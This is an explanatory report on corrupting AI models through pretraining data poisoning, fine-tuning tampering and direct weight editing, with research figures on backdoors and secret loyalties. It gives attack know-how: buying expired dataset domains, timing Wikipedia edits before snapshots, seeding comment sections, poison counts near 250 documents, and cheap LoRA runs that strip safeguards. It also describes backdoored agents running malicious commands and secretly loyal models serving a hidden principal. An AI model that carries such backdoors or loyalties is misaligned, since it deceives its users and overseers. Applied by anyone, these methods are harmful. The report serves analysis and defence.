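# Data poisoning, fine-tuning tampering and weight editing as ways to corrupt an AI model

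## How a model is built and the three places it can be corrupted

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and produces more of it, one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Chat assistants run on such models, as do agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. A model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of stored numbers that developers set through training rather than by hand. During training, the model processes a large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights at each step so that the model predicts the text slightly better. Anyone who can influence the text, the training or the stored weights can therefore influence the model's behavior without leaving suspicious code for a reviewer to find.

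Security specialists call the property at stake integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines it for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think it gets less attention than it should. Companies prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for preventing the theft of weights, but nobody has produced an equivalent for tampering.

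An attacker can corrupt a model in three ways. Data poisoning plants text in the material a model first learns from. Fine-tuning tampering corrupts a later round of training. Direct weight editing changes the model's stored numbers by calculation. The differences are easiest to see by following one model from raw text to everyday use.

### From web crawl to deployed agent

The developer first collects more text than any staff could read, mostly from the public web. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Software then cleans the text. For Meta's Llama models, it extracts the usable text from web pages, removes unsafe material and discards low-quality documents, according to *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues,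 2025).

An outsider can interfere at this stage without access to the developer's systems, because anyone can publish a web page or a code repository. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content at those addresses.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict the next token of all this text. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In preference learning, it shifts towards answers that people or other models rated higher. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Post-training datasets are far smaller than the web crawl and mostly private,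 so the people who could corrupt them are employees, intruders and the outside contractors who write examples.

After each stage the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights. Fully open projects may publish several of these. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes published checkpoints from six stages: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a separate public repository for each post-training stage and the release of the training data, so that outsiders can retrace the model's lineage. Most commercial developers keep such files on internal storage, where the public can't reach them but any insider or intruder with write access could alter them.

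The finished model then reaches users, either as a service on the developer's own servers or as an open-weight download. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the copy of an open-weight model that people run is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub, and that whoever uploaded that version could have changed it.

| Point in the model's life | Who can reach it | Route |
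|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who can publish online | Data poisoning |
| Post-training examples, ratings and runs | Employees, contractors, intruders; sometimes users, through feedback | Fine-tuning tampering |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | Its customers | Fine-tuning tampering |
| Stored checkpoint | Employees or intruders with write access | Direct weight editing |
| Open-weight copy | Anyone who downloads it | Fine-tuning tampering or direct weight editing |

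Attackers can also act after deployment, for example through prompt injection, where they hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. This leaves the weights unchanged, and a defender who controls the model's inputs can try to filter the instructions out. With a corrupted model, innocent-looking text can be enough to trigger the bad behavior, without any hidden instructions.

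He and colleagues doubt that the access in that table is realistic. They object that most poisoning research assumes an attacker can insert data, although developers guard their post-training sets and clean what they take from the web. The objection is strong for private data but weaker for web text, because anyone can publish online and the only doubt is whether the text survives cleaning. Experiments often assume that it does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the suitably strict assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the model, the training recipe or the eventual deployment, but it also assumes that the planted documents get into the corpus.

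### Three routes, and the cases on their borders

Each route can be used alone. In the data poisoning attack that Hu and colleagues describe, the attacker only adds documents, amounting to at most 0.1% of the pretraining text, and the developer unwittingly completes the attack by training as usual. In fine-tuning tampering, the attacker controls a later training run or the examples used in it. In direct weight editing, the attacker calculates new values for selected weights and writes them into the checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who can change this file before deployment but cannot control the software around the model or the machine it runs on.

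Researchers disagree on how to classify these attacks. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and finds that they use "poisoning" in several senses. It uses "data poisoning" for attacks that alter only training data, at any stage, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker also changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model. NIST instead classifies attacks by the attacker's powers, and puts fine-tuning services and downloaded weights together under "model control". Both schemes are reasonable, but for comparing what an attacker must obtain, the point of entry matters more than whether the attacker inserts text or numbers. Classifying by point of entry also settles most of the ambiguous cases.

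Poisoned post-training data counts as fine-tuning tampering, because a stranger can put up a web page but cannot normally add examples to a private dataset. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that such an attack generally requires an insider. They note exceptions: some post-training data is public, and users might coax a model into bad answers and then reward it with a "thumbs up", hoping that the developer trains on the ratings. These cases still count as fine-tuning tampering, even though access is much easier, because the damage happens in a later training run.

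An attacker could instead train a corrupted model elsewhere and swap it for the developer's own checkpoint. Although training produced the corruption, this belongs with direct weight editing because the attacker needs write access to storage and the same check works for both. Developers can detect a swapped or edited file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the recorded value. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on bad examples and publishes the result does so without breaking into anyone's storage, so that still counts as fine-tuning tampering.

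Some weight edits involve a little training. Zeng and colleagues calculate new values for a handful of the model's internal units and can then refine them with a few hundred training steps. This is still editing because those steps change only the edited weights. A language model can also make the edits instead of a person. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a language model receives another model's weights and a plain-language description of the desired behaviour, then changes the weights to produce it.

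### Backdoors and how to measure them

Most research on all three routes concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular cue is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. In some training examples, the attacker puts a short, odd phrase before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user, whether or not the user is right. The trained model corrects users who are wrong, but when the phrase is present, it agrees with a user who says the capital of Peru is Quito. The phrase is called the trigger, and the false agreement is called the payload.

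In an agent, the payload can be an action, such as a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. It runs only if it is in the exact format that the surrounding software accepts. The trigger can look ordinary. Hu and colleagues distinguish rare strings, which the attacker must plant where the agent will read them, from ordinary ones, such as a folder path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own computer supplies.

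Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 prompts that contain the trigger and 1,000 that don't, and sees the payload 920 times in the triggered set and 3 times in the ordinary one. Then:

- attack success rate = 920 / 1,000 = 92%
- false activation rate = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

The false activation rate deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a model handles 10 million requests a day and the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000, the model produces the payload in about 92 of the 100 requests that contain the trigger. It also produces the payload by accident about 30,000 times a day, and somebody will notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a false activation rate far below anything that 1,000 prompts can measure. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts finds no false activations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the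 usual 95% confidence level.

Published success rates need careful reading. For their headline rate, Hu and colleagues give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any output contains the payload. They reason that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This method produces higher rates than counting each attempt separately. If each independent attempt worked 5% of the time, the 32-attempt rate would be about 81%.

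"Clean accuracy" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. Khilar uses it to mean the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, which is a measure of competence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) study, among other things, a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They use the term to mean the share of outputs generated without the trigger in which the language doesn't switch, which is 100% minus the false activation rate. They also test how precisely the model has learned the trigger by using near-triggers, strings that resemble it but don't match it.

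### Whose model is it?

These measurements all assume that the attacker wants to corrupt a model that other people will use. Many attackers only want a model to stop refusing their harmful requests, and they have their own copy of it or an account with a fine-tuning service. NIST calls the first aim "integrity violation" and the second "misuse enablement". It calls the removal of safeguards by further training "fine-tuning circumvention".

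A person who strips the safeguards from a private copy of a model has nobody to deceive. The attack needs no trigger, and false activations don't matter, because the new behaviour is supposed to appear all the time. An audit doesn't help either, because the attacker owns the copy. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can at least inspect the examples and test the result, but nobody is in a position to check how a person modifies a downloaded model.

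One attack can also combine these aims. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues train a model to refuse harmful requests unless they include a trigger. An attacker who did this to a public chatbot would be corrupting a shared model in order to misuse it, and would again have reason to hide the tampering.

### From degraded performance to secret loyalty

Attackers who corrupt a shared model vary in ambition. The crudest attack is sabotage, which makes the model less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary benchmarks should reveal it. Systematic bias, such as a steady tilt towards one government's positions, is subtler. Banerjee and Aarne still consider it the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker's purposes, because the tilt is always present and an evaluator who asks enough political questions can find it. They add that removing the bias is harder than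 finding it. A fixed backdoor stays hidden during such tests unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

Secret loyalty is the most extreme case. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state or a company executive. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the concern that advanced systems of this kind could help their principal seize power.

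*A research agenda for secret loyalties* places secretly loyal models on two scales: how widely the loyalty activates, and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A password that triggers one fixed output is at the bottom of both scales, and is just a backdoor. A model at the top looks for opportunities to serve its loyalty in every conversation and chooses how to do so. The models that Lamerton and Roger (2026) built in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* fall in between. They encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already expresses extreme views in that politician's favour. Because there is no fixed trigger phrase or output, the test for false activation has to use near misses, in which the user mentions the same politician without the extremism or expresses the same extremism in favour of a different politician.

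Definitions of a secret loyalty differ on whether someone must have caused it deliberately. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires this, while the wording in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* does not. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If that is correct, the first definition would exclude the case. A secret loyalty also doesn't need its own method of attack. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the same poisoned data might give a weak model a simple bias and a more capable model a loyalty that it pursues with some cunning.

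### Five questions for comparing the routes

The first question about an attack is what the attacker needs access to and who has that access. The second is what resources it takes, which may include documents, training examples, computing time or expertise. For data poisoning, researchers often report the poison rate, the number of poisoned items divided by the total. Whether success depends on that rate or on the number of poisoned items matters greatly when the total runs to trillions of tokens, because even a tiny rate would then require a very large amount of poisoned data.

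Persistence is the attack success rate after the corrupted model has been changed again, for example by further training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues write it as P = ASR(δ(M)), where M is the corrupted model and δ is the later change. The effect of text planted in the web crawl has to survive all of post-training, while an edit to the final checkpoint only has to survive any training done after the edit.

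Whether an investigator can detect corruption depends on what they have access to, which may be the training data, only a chat window, or the weights and a trusted earlier copy to compare them with. Defences also have to match the point where the corruption entered. For example, a hash that matches the developer's record shows that nobody has altered the file since the record was made, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the model learned from web data during training.

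## Poisoning the pretraining data

Planted text can only do harm if it reaches the training corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two ways to get it there.

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

One way to poison pretraining data is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets consisting only of web addresses. Users of such a dataset download the content themselves, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

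The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets and ranked those for sale by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the first and 0.10% of the second. COYO-700M was vulnerable the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains hosting its images had already expired. The researchers also bought six domains per dataset, served an error page from them and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

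Those prices are for captioned images in 2023 and don't apply to language models, whose developers mostly train on archives that store the page text. Six of the datasets now include hashes of their images, so downloaders can detect when an image has been swapped.

The other attack in the paper, frontrunning, is more relevant to text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers snapshots instead, which for English start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article:

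predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

Most predictions of when an article would be saved to the snapshot were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Editors revert much vandalism within minutes, but roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour. From these two facts Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot and remain there after editors had repaired the live article. Their estimates for 35 other languages range from 0.95% to 25.3%.

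An attacker couldn't realistically poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. But if a few hundred documents are enough, as the experiments described below suggest, the attacker needs to poison far less. At a 6.5% success rate, about 3,850 malicious edits would leave 250 in the snapshot. Making that many without being stopped would be difficult but not implausible.

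### Comment sections and the HALFLIFE estimate

Wikipedia is a small target, making up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker could poison that larger part through comment sections, which let strangers put text on pages they don't own. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use and has no access to the developer's systems, but can post widely with automated software. Propaganda networks do much the same on social media, though here the text is meant to be collected by a web crawler.

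Posting a comment doesn't mean that a model will train on it. Graf and colleagues therefore built HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the probability that a planted text ends up in the final corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

The first is the chance that a page accepts outside text. The second is the chance that the comment remains after software fetches the page and reduces it to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

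To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. For the other two, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short question-and-answer texts, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
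| Page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Together, the three filters let through 5.5% of pages with malicious comments, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments. Graf and colleagues don't regard the difference as significant. The filters mostly test for decent English prose, and malicious comments can be well written. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds to help them pass made no significant difference either.

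Applied across Common Crawl, even a probability of 0.13% would cover about twice as many documents as the Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, the attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

The attack would take far fewer comments than pages, because only 3.4% of those pages have a comment section and a sensible attacker would skip the rest. By the paper's figures, about 4% of the comments that make it onto a page survive the rest of the process (71.9% × 5.5%), so getting 250 through would take roughly 6,300 successful posts.

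Posting a successful comment can be difficult, however. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% had a form that accepts posts without an account. Graf and colleagues didn't test their comments on live sites, which would have been unethical, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or for spam filters that aren't visible in a page's code. The estimate is also based on a single cleaning pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

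The method rules out some routes, including buying advertisements on other people's pages. Advertising networks load advertisements through scripts that run in the visitor's browser, and Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, and none of the text in the advertising slots came from an advertiser.

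To test whether the surviving comments would affect a model, they pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of its training tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data lowered the 71.5% to 54.0%, barely above the 51.3% of an unpoisoned model after the same fine-tuning.

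Even the smallest of these doses was large for a comment section. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the tested length. The calculation for 250 documents takes that number from a different experiment, which used much longer documents and a different payload.

### Seventy-two models and 250 documents

In that experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out how the amount of poison an attacker needs changes with model size. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They trained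 each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus, and did each of these runs three times with different random seeds.

Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model output gibberish in response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

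They measured perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for text that is close to random, by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in small and large models, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

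Earlier researchers had thought in percentages. Zhang and colleagues, in a 2024 study of pretraining poisoning, gave the attacker 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-weight model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attack that worked used

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

which is 0.00016% of 260 billion and about 620 times less than the 0.1% assumption. The gap widens as the corpus grows:

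| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (not tested) | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

If the number of documents needed is constant, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be no harder to poison than one of 12 billion. Souly and colleagues point out that it might well be easier, because a larger corpus draws on more places where an attacker can plant documents. If the attack instead required 8.9 million documents, almost no one could carry it out.

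The last row of the table extrapolates far beyond the experiment, whose corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is another 58 times larger, and the row also extends the result to models with far more than 13 billion weights. The data show no sign of the constant breaking down, but they don't establish that it holds at this scale.

There is a little evidence from larger scales. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers poisoned their own pretraining data with trigger phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. Each poisoned sample appeared once among trillions of tokens, yet all three models learned to switch, and the larger ones did so more reliably. Dilution on that scale therefore doesn't prevent a backdoor. But the developers fixed the amount of poison in advance, so their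 result doesn't show how little would have been enough. *Apertus* (2025) describes a similar exercise in a multilingual open model, which used a very small number of harmless poison examples to explore scales that nobody had studied.

### Count against percentage

Souly and colleagues tested the distinction more directly on Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight model from its halfway point and added poisoned samples to teach it a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Across runs of 300 further training steps, they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with a lower share took longer to learn the backdoor, but after the same number of poisoned samples, all the runs had reached about the same attack success rate, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in.

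The way poisoned samples were distributed across batches made some difference. A model trains in batches, here of 1,024 samples, and updates its weights once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned samples into each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so a hundred samples in one batch have less effect than a hundred spread over many. Pages planted on the open web end up scattered through the corpus, so an attacker would get the more effective distribution without extra effort.

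The timing hardly mattered. The researchers took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a run of 143,000 steps and trained each on batches made entirely of poison. With the learning rate held equal, all three reached a high success rate after four batches, although the last checkpoint had already seen four times as much clean text as the first. A formula that they fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the size of the dataset:

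attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison. The numbers make sense if β counts whole poisoned batches, since the formula then gives 90% at β = 4. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well.

Early poisoning does give the attacker one advantage, because the clean training that follows makes the model respond more precisely to the trigger, and so makes the backdoor harder to catch. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger, as well as to the trigger itself. Further training on clean text quickly removed most of these mistakes, while the backdoor faded slowly.

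A model can train on 20 times more clean text without an attacker needing more poisoned examples, probably in part because larger models learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, tested 23 language models and found the larger ones more vulnerable to poisoned training data. If a larger model's faster learning roughly offsets the dilution from the extra clean text, the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same.

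That can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million and 2-billion-weight models were about as vulnerable when trained on double the usual data as on half of it, with no change in their size. Diluting the poison with more clean data must therefore have little effect, at least over that range. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples that contradict the backdoor. Clean training would then weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes. The slow fading in the Pythia runs fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

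On this account, other kinds of damage should behave differently, and one of them does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary clean text as the poisoned share ε of its training data grows. They found an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They also show what a simple theory would predict. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε. Near the optimum the loss then rises with the square of that shift, so a should be 2, and ten times more clean data would cut the damage a hundredfold. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Whatever the exact exponent,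 the share is what counts here. A saboteur who wants a generally worse model has to keep pace with the growth of the corpus, while someone planting a backdoor may not.

One type of targeted attack may also be an exception. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned fine-tuning data that changes a model's attitudes, such as by making it fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. In these experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and the researchers conclude that the percentage matters rather than the count. That comparison alone could also mean that 2,000 examples were already enough. Still, clean data could plausibly counteract a broad change of attitude, which affects a lot of ordinary text, even though it can't counteract a response to a rare string.

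### Is gibberish too easy?

Gibberish is about the easiest payload for a backdoor, because almost any random output will do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that making a mid-sized model produce nonsense with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

The Pythia experiments partly address this. Their backdoor makes the model switch to German, which requires it to keep writing coherently, and the number of poisoned samples still determined whether the attack worked. Souly and colleagues found the same for a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers, although they planted that one during fine-tuning. But the total number of poisoned samples in the Pythia runs ranged from about 300 to about 15,000, so the runs are better evidence that the number needed stays constant than that it is 250.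 Switching language is also still a simple response to a fixed trigger.

The only figures so far for a payload that an attacker might actually want come from Hu and colleagues, who tried to make an agent run a malicious command in response to a rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, a much weaker effect than the gibberish attack achieved with a tenth as many. With 500,000 documents, it worked on 20.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run and allows 32 attempts per prompt. Because the corpus stayed the same size, the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage. The results do suggest that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the payload, a question that Souly and colleagues leave open.

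Gibberish payloads are also easy to remove before training. Souly and colleagues inserted their documents directly into the corpus, bypassing any quality filter, which should remove long strings of random tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages with several kinds of planted text. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger in comments designed to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%.

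The payload that needs the fewest documents is also among the most likely to be removed in cleaning, while fluent prose gets through more easily but had a weaker effect on the finished model. The most important finding from the 72 models is that the amount of poison required didn't grow with the corpus. The figure of 250 documents applies to one payload and assumes, in the attacker's favour, that every poisoned document gets into the training data. Defenders shouldn't assume that a serious attack would take 250 documents, or that it would take hundreds of times more.

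### The DeepSeek R1 claim

It is hard to say whether anyone has done this to a real model. Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of their expired-domain attack, which would have been possible for years before they described it. They searched for domains that had changed both owner and images since each dataset came out. They found none in LAION-400M and one in a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, but that domain's new owner was only serving advertisements.

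The best-known claim of a real case concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator keeps a public code repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safeguards. In the post *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator reported that a short prompt mentioning Pliny could make R1 drop its safeguards without internet access. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository and that this was a real case of data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, but they cite only that post.

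The evidence is weak. Figueroa and Pliny infer what was in the training data from how the model behaved. They don't report a search of that data, confirmation from DeepSeek or a comparison with a model that had never seen the repository. One of the two also planted the text and has an interest in the result. Pliny is well known online, so R1 could instead have learned who he is and what he does from ordinary posts and articles. A request to behave like the models described there might then work as a jailbreak even without the planted text. They could have easily checked this by trying the same prompt with an invented name.

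The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny used a similar trick with a different mechanism to get Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. The model used its search tool to find text that Pliny had put online months before. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. The Qwen case shows that the two kinds of attack can look the same to a user in a chat, but it doesn't refute the claim about R1, which reportedly had no web access during the test.

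DeepSeek may well have trained R1 on the repository, since training data normally includes public code. It could check by searching its corpus. A match wouldn't show that the repository caused the behaviour. Showing that would require training a comparable model without it.

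## Tampering through fine-tuning

Tampering through fine-tuning is much more predictable than planting text on the web. An attacker who plants text can't see whether it reached the training corpus, and most of the model's training is still to come. Fine-tuning uses smaller datasets and shorter runs. Each example is already a request with a reply, so the attacker can show the model exactly what to do.

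### What one example does to the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the training software gives the model a request x and a desired reply y, and computes a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds that reply. The loss is the sum of −log p over the reply's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives each one. The software then computes the gradient ∇L, which records for every weight how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. It moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

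θ_new = θ_old − (η / m) × [∇L(x₁, y₁) + … + ∇L(xₘ, yₘ)]

Here θ is the set of all the weights, m is the number of examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

An example changes the weights most when the model gives the desired token a low probability. At the model's output, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a safety-trained model gives a probability of 1% to the word that would begin a helpful answer to a harmful request, the push is 0.99, close to its maximum. For an ordinary example whose next word the model already predicts with 99% confidence, the push is only 0.01. A few dozen examples that go against the model's existing behaviour can therefore have more effect than thousands that match it.

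The formula also helps explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. If the gradients stayed roughly the same throughout a run, the poison would move the weights by a total of η/m times the sum of the poisoned examples' gradients, which doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. Clean examples also move the weights, but they undo the poison only where they push the same weights the other way. The argument is rough, because gradients change as the weights change and most developers use an optimiser that rescales each step.

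A backdoor also requires contrasting training examples. A model that sees only harmful requests with helpful answers learns to answer harmful requests in general. If the dataset also contains harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, the two sets of examples train opposite responses to the features they share, so the model learns to use the trigger, the main difference between them, to decide whether to answer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned "conditional instruction".

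### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory because the training software has to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, commonly about 16 bytes per weight in total. At that rate, a model with 72 billion weights needs roughly 1,150 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics card holds.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this cost. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

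W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, its adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many, and only those need gradients and running averages. Training so few weights sacrifices little in practice because many changes of behaviour, including the loss of refusals, don't require a complicated change to the weights.

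A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, so 72 billion of them take up 36 gigabytes. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, used it at rank 16 to fine-tune models of up to that size. Each run took three to nine hours on at most four Nvidia A6000s, workstation cards that a small company could own or rent.

After training, the attacker can add B × A to W and discard the adapter. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes how the company did this to a model with 600 million weights. The merged file has the same structure as the original. Someone with both files can see that the weights differ, but not what the change does.

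### Customers, contractors and redistributors

Three kinds of attacker can use these methods, and they differ a good deal in what they can see.

| Attacker | Can see | Can control | Whom the damage reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Their own examples and the tuned model's replies | The examples and a few settings | The customer, and users of whatever they build on the model |
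| Contractor or insider who supplies post-training data | Their own work and instructions, usually little else | Some of the examples or ratings | Everyone who uses the released model |
| Redistributor of an open-weight model | Weights, data and test results | The whole training run | Anyone who downloads the copy |

A customer who fine-tunes a model through its provider never holds the weights, and the provider can screen both the training examples and the tuned model. The tuned model normally serves only that customer, so this route is more useful to people who want a capable model without its safeguards than to people who want to deceive others. People can also remove safeguards with little trouble by tampering with open-weight models on their own hardware. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes tests, run with the research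 group FAR.AI, in which tampering defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models tried.

Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. A contractor who tampers with the data knows little about how it will be used, because other people decide how much of it to include, what to mix with it and what training comes afterwards. The contractor can test the attack on an open-weight model, but the target may react differently. If the attack succeeds, it reaches every user of the developer's model. An employee who runs the training job has far more control and can choose the settings as well as the data.

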